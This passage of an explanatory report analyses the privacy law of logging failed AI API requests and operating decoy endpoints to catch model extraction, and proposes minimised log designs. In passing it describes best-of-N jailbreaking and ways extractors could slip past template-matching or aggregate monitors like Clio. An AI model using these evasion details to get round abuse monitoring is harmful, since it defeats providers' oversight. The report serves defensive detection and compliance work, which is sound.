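Data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. It doesn't forbid storing prompts, but the provider has to explain, for each type of failure, why storing less would not be enough. For example, to recognise the attackers who asked for answers of −1 tokens, a provider needs the rejected number but not the text that came with it.

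The GDPR's storage limitation principle also restricts how long logs can be kept, but it sets no number of days, so regulators' advice matters. The CNIL's 2021 recommendation on logging is to keep security logs for six months to a year, or up to three years in some cases where the risks justify it. The CNIL wrote this mainly for logs of what an organisation's own users do inside a system, so the range is only a rough guide for failed requests from strangers.

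The provider also has to give notice of the purposes, the legal ground, the kinds of recipient and the retention period, or at least how it decides on that period. It doesn't have to publish its thresholds. It could write, "We keep the address, time and error type of failed requests for 90 days to detect stolen keys and the copying of our models," which would give customers a lot of information without revealing much to extractors.

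People can also ask for a copy of the data about them and object to its use. An extractor's employee could in principle request a copy to learn what the provider has detected. The provider can withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, but it can't refuse every request on suspicion alone.

### Device fingerprints and consent

Fingerprinting means recognising a device from a combination of characteristics, such as its browser version, fonts and screen size. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. There are exceptions for transmitting a message and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies even when the information isn't personal data, and a legitimate interest under the GDPR doesn't replace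 consent.

A script that makes a browser list its fonts clearly gains access to the device. The law is less clear about headers and connection details, because a client sends them to every server unprompted. One reading is that receiving these details doesn't count as gaining access, and the other is that the provider needs consent once it combines them to recognise the device. The first reading fits the wording better, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's privacy regulators together, has interpreted "gaining access" broadly in its guidelines on Article 5(3).

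In a 2012 opinion on cookies, the Board's predecessor accepted that a website can set a cookie without consent to detect repeated failed logins, because this protects a service that the user has asked for. A provider could make the same argument for a fingerprint that detects stolen keys. The argument is much weaker when the fingerprint protects only the provider's model, because users did not ask for that protection.

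### The balancing test on two logs

A service can search for extractors in failed requests using a short log or a full one. The short log keeps the address, time and error code of each failed request for 90 days, while the full log keeps the entire body for a year. As a hypothetical example, if the service rejects a million requests a day and one rejected body in 1,000 contains a password, a key or an intimate detail, the full log would collect 1,000 such bodies a day.

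| | Short log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries stored at any time | 90 million | 365 million |
| Entries with a secret or an intimate detail from the body | 0 | 365,000 |
| What an employee could read | Where and when requests failed | Customers' letters, code and conversations |
| What a thief could do with it | Connect some addresses to a service | Use the working keys and expose the people in the prompts |

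Both logs serve the same interest in stopping stolen access and unauthorised copying. The size of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported shows that this interest is real. But without a measured failure rate for extractions, a provider can't easily show how many extractors either log would expose. That uncertainty weakens the case for both logs, especially the full one, because it is more intrusive.

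Keeping the full log is hard to justify as necessary. Someone who tries 500 keys from one address can be detected by the number of keys, whatever prompts they send. Detailed prompts would help to recognise harvesting, but most harvesting requests succeed and so don't appear in an error log.

The short log may omit too much and be deleted too soon. It has no key identifier, so a provider can't use it to tell one broken script from an attacker with 500 keys. According to Anthropic, the Alibaba campaign ran from May to July. With 90-day retention, a provider that discovered such a campaign on 31 August would already have deleted the entries from May, and the early failures are the most likely to show an extractor testing access. The full log's one-year retention is therefore easier to defend than its contents. Adding a scrambled key identifier to the short log and keeping it for six months would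 probably still be proportionate.

The balance depends partly on what customers can reasonably expect. Most would expect a service to record that a request failed, but fewer would expect it to keep for a year the letter they included in that request, especially as they got no output. People whose details appear in someone else's prompt have no expectations, because they don't know about the request.

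Prompts can also contain health, religious or sexual information, for which Article 9 of the GDPR requires a justification beyond legitimate interests. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers a mixed collection if it contains even one sensitive item and the company can't separate the items when it collects them. A strict reading would rule out most full logs. Providers could reply that they don't seek sensitive details and can't prevent customers from sending them. That argument is stronger for prompts the service has to read to answer than for rejected prompts it chooses to keep.

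The short log would probably pass, as long as few employees can read it and the privacy notice mentions it. The full log would probably fail, but a provider could still justify keeping complete requests from particular accounts once it had a specific reason to suspect them, with a deadline for deleting the requests if the suspicion wasn't confirmed.

### Visitors to a decoy

Visitors to a decoy endpoint have no contract with its operator and haven't read a privacy notice. *Honeypots and honeynets: issues of privacy* (Sokol, Míšek and Husák, 2017) treats visitors' IP addresses as personal data under EU law and looks to the operator's legitimate interest in security as a legal ground for collecting them. It also distinguishes decoys that protect a particular network from those used for research. Recital 49 of the GDPR, on network security, fits the protective kind better. A research decoy can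 rely on the GDPR's more lenient rules for scientific research, but it is debatable whether those rules cover a security company that publishes attack statistics to advertise its products.

The balance favours the operator more for a decoy than for an error log, since ordinary customers have no reason to visit a decoy. There are still interests on the other side, because many visitors are researchers who scan the internet openly and others are programs with a wrong address in their settings. A misconfigured hospital program could send patient notes to a decoy that imitates Ollama, and the decoy would record them.

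Someone other than the person who connects to the decoy may also have written the prompt. If a reseller unknowingly routes its customers' conversations through a decoy, the operator records private messages from people who thought they were using a chatbot. These can be very sensitive, like the sexual role-play that Permiso captured. An operator who only wants to study scanning could reduce the problem by keeping just the start of each prompt.

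Notice is the most awkward requirement, because a sign that reads "this is a decoy" defeats the purpose. There are two views of what the GDPR demands:

- Article 13 covers data that an operator collects from the person concerned. EU guidelines on transparency include data from observation, such as from cameras and network equipment. Article 13 has no exception for secrecy, so the operator would have to give some notice, perhaps a general statement on its website that it runs decoys on unspecified addresses.
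- Article 14 covers data from other sources. It excuses notice that would be impossible, take a disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose. An operator could argue that this fits data about people who appear only in other people's prompts. It is harder to apply to the visitor's own address.

A general statement on the operator's website is sensible on either view, because it takes little effort and doesn't reveal which servers are fake. Under Article 11, an operator that can't identify a visitor doesn't have to collect more data just to answer that visitor's requests.

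Publishing logged addresses needs more care than collecting them. Security companies often list the addresses of suspected attackers so that others can block them. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but decoy logs can record the wrong sender, for example when a container replaces every visitor's address or someone forges the source. Addresses are also reassigned, so an old list might block an uninvolved household. If the operator labels an identifiable visitor as a criminal, Article 10 may also apply. It restricts the use of data about criminal offences to public authorities and to cases that EU or national law authorises.

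The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Using a decoy to identify returning visitors and track what they do over several weeks could count as monitoring, but logging a single contact probably wouldn't.

### Pending changes in the EU

The EU may soon change several of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Foley & Lardner's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position, which keeps the existing definition and adds a new Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) interprets the article as an application of *EDPS v SRB*. Data could be personal for the company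 that holds the key and for its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

The privacy group noyb fears a much larger change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb expects that user IDs and IP addresses will regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies will largely decide for themselves whether their data are personal. The disagreement may not matter much for a provider's own error log, because the provider can connect keys with accounts. But a decoy operator often has only an IP address. On Lewis Silkin's reading, the operator would still have to consider how it could identify the person behind that address, as in *Breyer*, while on noyb's reading it might treat most of its log as anonymous.

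Other parts of the Council's text would affect these logs more directly:

- Companies would have 96 hours to report a data breach, and only if it was likely to result in a high risk to people. A provider that found a few readable keys in a restricted log might no longer have to report them.
- The duty to give notice would be lighter in low-risk situations, which could help the operators of simple decoys.
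- A company could reject a request for personal data as excessive if it could demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's example is someone who sends many similar requests solely to harm the company. An extractor who sent one request to find out what a detector had recorded might not qualify.
- Consent would be unnecessary for more uses of cookies, including keeping a user's device secure, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Fingerprinting that protects a provider's model is a different purpose.

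noyb also objects to a new article that would presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data in the context of AI. A provider might argue that this covers logs that protect a language model, or any log that it analyses with one. The data would still have to be necessary, so the article wouldn't obviously rescue a full log.

None of this is law yet. The Council can't start negotiations until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

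The logging duties in the EU's AI Act mostly don't cover error logs or decoys. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A general-purpose model behind an API isn't automatically a high-risk system. Even for a high-risk system, a request with an invalid key never reaches the model, so it is doubtful that the failure counts as an event in the system's operation. A timeout that leaves a hospital without an answer is more likely to count. A decoy with prepared replies contains no AI system.

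Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act's preamble mentions model theft in this context. A provider could cite that as a reason to look for extractors. But the Act doesn't require any particular log, and the GDPR still applies.

### Wiretap law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of an electronic communication without permission. The contents are the substance of the message, such as a prompt. A party to a communication may record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrongful act. An API provider can argue that it is a party because the customer addressed the request to it. The operator of a decoy can make the same argument, because the visitor chose to contact that machine. The argument is weaker for a gateway that passes requests on to another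 company.

Such intermediaries may be able to rely on the provider exception, which allows the provider of an electronic communication service to intercept messages in the normal course of business when this is a necessary part of delivering the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The exception doesn't permit unlimited reading. In *United States v. McLaren* (1997), a mobile-phone fraud case, a federal court in Florida looked for a substantial connection between the monitoring and the fraud under investigation. By that standard, it would be easier for a provider to justify reading the requests from a key it believed to be stolen than reading everyone's failed requests.

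It isn't settled whether a company that sells access to an AI model is a provider of this kind. The Act's definition includes any service that lets users send or receive electronic communications, which arguably covers a model's API. But courts have found that online shops and airlines merely use such services to sell something else, and one could say the same of an AI company. If a court agreed, the company would lose the provider exception but could still argue that it was a party to the communication.

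Addresses, times and error codes aren't the contents of a communication. A separate federal law covers collecting them, with exceptions for operating a service and protecting it from abuse, so a log limited to these details raises few problems under federal law. State laws can be stricter. California, for example, generally requires every party's consent before anyone records a confidential communication.

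### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A provider that finds an extractor may want to warn its competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's address and method, with each other or with the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protection from antitrust claims and from liability for monitoring internal systems for cybersecurity. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), companies particularly value that the Act's permissions apply "notwithstanding" other laws, which would include the Wiretap Act.

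In return, before sharing an indicator, a company must review it or use a technical tool to remove any information that the company knows to be about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. If an attacker at one IP address tried 4,000 unknown keys in an hour and then succeeded with a stolen one, the company could share the IP address, the times and the pattern of errors. It would normally have to remove the name and email address of the customer whose key was stolen. This rule is less demanding than the GDPR, under which even the attacker's IP address can be personal data.

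The Act may not cover every extraction. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information, and excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service or licence. Extraction with stolen keys clearly meets this definition. If the extractor has a paid account, the provider could argue that copying a model's abilities harms the model's confidentiality, and that business terms aren't consumer terms. The extractor could respond that the provider supplied every answer voluntarily and that only the terms forbade using them. No court appears to have decided the point.

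Companies can't rely on the Act staying in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026 and renewed it in February. A further extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

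On 3 December, Senate leaders were still negotiating a package that might combine government funding with the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). If the Act lapses again, companies can still share indicators, but Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* notes that its liability protections don't apply to exchanges after an expiry. A company would then need a separate legal justification for each exchange, and the safest indicators to share would be those without prompts or customer names.

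## Keeping less data while still detecting extraction

A provider that has to justify every field in its error log can shrink the log in several ways. Each removes some personal data, and most also remove something a detector could use. How much is lost depends on what the detector compares. For example, a detector can count the keys tried from one address without any prompts, but it needs a consistent label for that address.

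### Dropping request bodies and removing secrets

A provider can cut the most data by not storing the bodies of failed requests. This keeps the prompts, and any passwords or private details in them, out of the logs and doesn't affect tests that only count errors. But the provider can't later search old requests for a pattern it didn't anticipate. To limit this loss, it can record a few details from a fixed list, such as which setting was wrong and whether its value was negative, too large or of the wrong type. Those details would have been enough to spot the −1 requests from the stolen AWS account.

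The status code and general error type aren't enough to distinguish probing from legitimate customers' errors. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives two examples of a 400 error with the same general type. One occurs when an organisation set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requests a feature that its agreement excludes. The other occurs when an organisation whose contract forbids storage requests Claude Fable 5, which requires 30 days of storage. Both errors probably come from unusually careful customers, but they have the same code and type as errors from someone testing impossible settings. The full error message would separate them, but it can also repeat part of the request, including a password pasted into the wrong field. A provider can avoid storing that text by recording only a number that identifies the standard message.

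If a provider needs some complete bodies, it can run a program that removes secrets from them before writing them to disk. Such a program can easily find API keys, because they often begin with a fixed prefix, but passwords made of ordinary words are harder to detect. If 1,000 rejected bodies a day contain a secret or an intimate detail, as in the earlier example, and the program catches 95% of them, 50 a day still get through, and a 30-day log will hold 1,500.

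If a provider deletes stolen keys from its logs, it loses a good clue. If it instead replaces each key with a code, always using the same code for the same key, it can still count how many keys a client has tried.

### Shortening and scrambling network addresses

An address in IPv4, the older version of the internet's address system, consists of four numbers from 0 to 255. Deleting the last number gives 256 addresses the same label. This makes it harder to single out a household, but it also mixes the failures of everyone in the group. If all 256 addresses are in use and each has a 1% chance of an innocent failure on a given day, the chance that a scanner shares its label with at least one of them is

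$$1-0.99^{255}\approx0.92$$

With the newer IPv6, shortening can improve detection. One home connection usually has at least $2^{64}$ addresses, and a device can move between them. Keeping only the first half of the address puts them all under one label, so moving no longer hides repeated failures. (It does little for privacy, since the label may still point to one household.)

Hashing replaces an address with a code that nobody can calculate backwards, but anyone with the log can still recover an IPv4 address by hashing every possible address and looking for a match. There are only $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) IPv4 addresses, so this takes about seven minutes at ten million hashes a second. Hashing protects long random API keys much better, because there are too many possible keys to try.

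A keyed hash adds a secret value to the calculation, so an outsider can't repeat it. The provider still can, which means the log remains personal data in its hands. If the provider changes the secret every day and destroys the old one, it can no longer reverse the old codes, but it also can't link one day's entries with the next day's. Suppose someone at one address tries two leaked keys a day from 1 to 24 July, and every attempt fails:

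| Lifetime of the secret | Most failures the provider can link to the address |
|---|---|
| One day | 2 |
| One week | 14 |
| One month | 48 |

With assumed failure rates of 20% and 80%, an address that fails twice a day brings the sequential test's ratio to 16 on the first day, below the threshold of 99. If the secret changes daily, the ratio restarts from 1 each morning and the test never flags the address, whereas with a weekly secret it flags the address on the second day. Rotation weakens detection most for requests with unknown keys and less for requests with valid keys, because the provider can use the account instead of the address when the key is valid.

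### Counts and sketches

A provider can also store totals, such as the number of 401 errors per hour. Totals grow when one client repeats a request, so it may be more useful to count distinct clients. HyperLogLog, a method that Flajolet and colleagues published in 2007, does this without a list of the clients. It hashes each client's identifier and uses the first 14 bits of the result to choose one of 16,384 registers. It then counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits, and the register keeps the longest run so far. Long runs are rare, so they suggest that many different clients have passed through. With $m$ registers, the standard error is about

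$$\frac{1.04}{\sqrt{m}}=\frac{1.04}{128}\approx0.8\%$$

The sketch takes up about 12 kilobytes. A provider can count the distinct clients in a week by merging the seven daily sketches, keeping the largest value for each register.

A counting error of 0.8% can hide a campaign. On a service with a million clients a day, it amounts to about 8,000 clients, twice the number of users in the first pattern that OpenAI found in July. But if the provider counts only clients that make a particular rare mistake, and there are normally 500 of those, another 4,000 would be obvious. The sketch still couldn't be used to identify them, so the provider would need a second, short-lived log to investigate.

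A sketch isn't fully anonymous either. Someone who knows the hash function can check whether adding a particular address would change a register. If it would, the address wasn't already in the sketch. Otherwise, it may have been. Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin (2019) showed in *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* that estimators other than HyperLogLog also leak this kind of information. A secret hash prevents outsiders from checking, but the provider has to use the same secret every day to merge sketches from different days.

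Other sketches compare texts. Google creates what it calls "anonymized shingles" from requests to the Cyber Permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon. Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words. Two prompts of 30 words each contain 28 three-word shingles. If both begin with the same 20-word template, they share 18 of their 38 distinct shingles, or 47%, while unrelated prompts share almost none. Comparing shingles could reveal thousands of prompts built on one template without storing the prompts, but an extractor who rewords the template each time would escape detection. Google doesn't explain how it makes the shingles anonymous. An unkeyed hash would be weak, because anyone could hash common three-word phrases and look for matches.

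### Storing embeddings instead of text

The MMD test compares whole windows of queries using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces from text. A provider could therefore delete the text, keep the embeddings and still run the test. However, an embedding of 768 numbers takes up about three kilobytes, more than many short prompts, and it can reveal the original text.

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings defeated the basic attack without much harm to text search, though an attacker could train on noisy embeddings too.

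That attack requires access to the encoder, but hiding the encoder may not protect the embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one without any matching pairs. The translations preserved enough meaning to reveal sensitive information about the documents. Stored embeddings therefore need about the same protection as stored prompts.

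Averages are safer. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, describe how to convert each embedding into a vector $z$ so that multiplying two vectors gives roughly the similarity $k$ that the MMD formula uses. The averages over pairs then reduce to two average vectors, one for the harmless sample and one for the window:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\lVert\bar z_x-\bar z_y\rVert^2$$

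(This leaves out a small correction for each query's similarity with itself.) With 2,000 numbers per vector, a window takes about 8 kilobytes, compared with 4.6 megabytes for 1,500 separate embeddings. The provider could keep one total per account per day and add the totals if it later linked the accounts.

The provider could no longer read the queries behind an alarm or repeat the test with a better encoder. An average of two or three queries could still reveal their subject, so each group would need a minimum size. The approximation also adds noise, which matters most for diluted attacks that are already hard to detect with the full test.

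### Short retention with longer holds

A provider can also keep every field but delete most entries quickly, holding only flagged ones for longer. Suppose a service logs a million failed requests a day, keeps them for seven days, and holds each day's 1,000 most suspicious for 180 days. It would store about 7.2 million entries at any time, compared with 180 million if it kept everything for 180 days.

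A hold can preserve only the logs that still exist when it begins. If a campaign starts quietly on 1 July and the provider notices it at its peak on 24 July, a seven-day log goes back only to 17 July. The records of the first 16 days, when the extractor was most likely to be testing access, are gone. A 30-day log would still contain the beginning, as long as the provider began the hold by 31 July.

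Long holds also mostly affect harmless customers if extraction is rare. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, 77% of flagged accounts were harmless. A provider should therefore end a hold as soon as an investigation clears the customer.

### What the large providers keep

The published terms mostly concern prompts and answers. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can include prompts and answers as well as classifier results. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Its developer documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, which is consistent with the 30-day limit if Anthropic normally deletes the content well before then. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets 55 days for the Gemini API, the longest default of the four companies.

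Microsoft reviews Azure traffic automatically without storing it, but may store a sample for human review when it detects signs of abuse. The current terms give no retention period for these samples. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, written by a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025), gave a limit of 30 days.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content | Ways to have less stored |
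|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to protect the service or others | Approved customers can exclude their content |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years | Zero retention on request, for most models |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | None in these terms |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
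| Microsoft Azure | Not stored for automated review | A sample, for an unstated period | Approved customers can turn off storage and human review |

None of these terms sets a separate retention period for rejected requests. A developer may also hold a second copy of successful traffic. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, developer-owned logging is on by default for Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026.

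The main change in 2026 was towards keeping more data. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers whose contracts had forbidden storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. The rule now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models. Google Cloud also logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days when customers use these Claude models, or OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna.

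Anthropic doesn't give extraction as a reason for the rule, but the same argument applies to it.

### Monitoring when nothing is stored

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. It can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through and keep only the result, and it can count requests, tokens and errors. OpenAI's terms separate customer content from "system data", which covers account details, metadata and usage statistics without that content. A zero-retention contract with this separation allows the provider to keep an error log without request bodies.

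Sequential testing suits these contracts because the provider needs to store only the current value of the ratio for each account, updating it after every success or failure. At eight bytes per value, a million accounts would take eight megabytes. However, the provider can't rerun the test on past requests with different assumptions, and has little evidence to show a customer who disputes a flag.

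Zero-retention contracts also have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse to report them, as US law requires. With advance notice, it can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Without stored text, a provider can't compare today's prompts with last week's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing checks for zero-retention customers consider one interaction at a time. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system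 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, but two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers still check all their traffic.

These systems are poorly suited to detecting extraction. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. That works when someone has stolen a bank's key, but if the customer is the extractor, the flag only warns them. OpenAI's version is more useful here because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. But neither announcement explains whether the system can compare text held by different customers, which it would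 have to do to find a campaign spread over thousands of accounts.

This gap may matter less than it seems, because extractors will struggle to get these contracts. OpenAI requires approval, and Anthropic's customers must arrange them through its sales team. A new account under a false name would normally stay on the default terms, so its prompts would be in the 30-day log. The greater risk is probably an approved company that resells access or whose keys have leaked.

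### Aggregate analysis with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading individual conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system embeds the summaries and groups similar ones, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

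Clio has already exposed a network of coordinated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. Extraction with a common template could show up similarly, for example as a group of requests for step-by-step physics solutions that doubles in size within a week.

Clio's minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides small extractions. If an extractor forwards its own chatbot users' questions, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing, the conversations would scatter across hundreds of ordinary groups. Group descriptions also don't identify anyone, so for safety investigations Anthropic runs a version whose results authorised staff can trace back to accounts. This gives up part of the privacy that makes Clio attractive. Conversations must also be stored long enough for Clio to summarise them, and Anthropic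 excludes some customers with zero-retention contracts from the analysis.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can order a company to keep logs beyond their planned retention period. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order covered most ChatGPT plans and API customers without a zero-retention contract. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt.

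The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, 136 days after the order. An answer from the first day, which OpenAI would normally have deleted by mid-June, was still stored when the duty ended. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

The case was not about extraction, and most of the people in the logs were not involved in it. An error log of rejected prompts could end up in a lawsuit the same way. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. Encryption and strict access rules would not have protected them, because OpenAI would still have had the data.

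### A record of a failed request

Suppose that on 1 July 2026 someone with a valid API key requests an answer of −1 tokens. With the record below, an investigator could run the tests for stolen access and link the request to later harvesting. The suggested retention periods are based on a campaign that peaks within weeks and may take another month or two to discover.

| Field | Stored value | Retention | Reason |
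|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 July 2026, 09:14 | 180 days | Minutes are precise enough to find accounts that started together |
| Request ID | Random code | 30 days | An engineer may need it to answer a complaint |
| Account | Keyed hash, with one secret for the whole period | 180 days | Connects this test with later requests |
| API key | Keyed hash | 180 days | Shows how many keys a client has tried |
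| Network address | 203.0.113.42, later only 203.0.113 | 30 days in full, then shortened until day 180 | Exact matches are most reliable while the address is recent |
| Endpoint and model | Text generation, a listed model | 180 days | Shows what access the client was testing |
| Error | 400, standard message 17 | 180 days | Separates this failure from harmless 400s |
| Rejected setting | Maximum answer length, negative | 180 days | No model accepts such a value |
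| Client software | Official Python library, main version | 30 days | Reveals waves of errors from outdated software |
| Request body | Nothing | None | None of the tests uses it |

If the provider discovered the campaign on 31 August, it would no longer have the full address but would still have the link to the account. Few employees should have the secret behind that link. A request with an unknown key would have no account to store, so keeping a hash of the full address for 180 days would be worth the extra intrusion.

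### A record of a decoy contact

On 3 July, a visitor finds a decoy that imitates LiteLLM, a gateway to commercial models. The visitor uses an API key that the provider planted in an old configuration file and sends a short prompt.

| Field | Stored value | Retention | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 July 2026, 02:31:07 | 180 days | Seconds help to match visits to several decoys |
| Network address | Full address, as the firewall recorded it | 90 days, then shortened until day 180 | The same visitor may open an account soon afterwards, but addresses change hands |
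| Decoy | Server 3, imitation LiteLLM, version 2 | 180 days | Shows what the visitor could see |
| Path and model | Text generation, the model name requested | 180 days | Shows which access the visitor wanted |
| Key | "Planted key 12", or a keyed hash of any other key | 180 days | Shows where the visitor found the key without storing a working one |
| Prompt | First 100 characters, after removal of secrets | 30 days | Distinguishes a greeting from a task |
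| Prompt length and shingles | A number and a set of keyed hashes | 180 days | Reveals a template that returns with new questions |
| Reply | Number of the prepared reply and its unique marker | 2 years | A copied model may take many months to appear |
| End of connection | Whether the client received the whole reply | 180 days | An extractor needs complete answers |
| Known scanner | Yes or no | 180 days | Keeps research scans out of the alerts |

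The prompt is the most sensitive field, because it may come from a reseller's customer or a misconfigured hospital program. Storing only the first 100 characters limits the harm, but makes an agent's long instructions hard to distinguish from an extraction template, since either may begin with the same text in every request. Recording the prompt's length and shingles partly makes up for this.

After 180 days, the provider would keep only the prepared reply's number and its marker. If the marker turned up in a competitor's model a year later, the provider could tell that the text came from a decoy but could no longer look up who had collected it or when.
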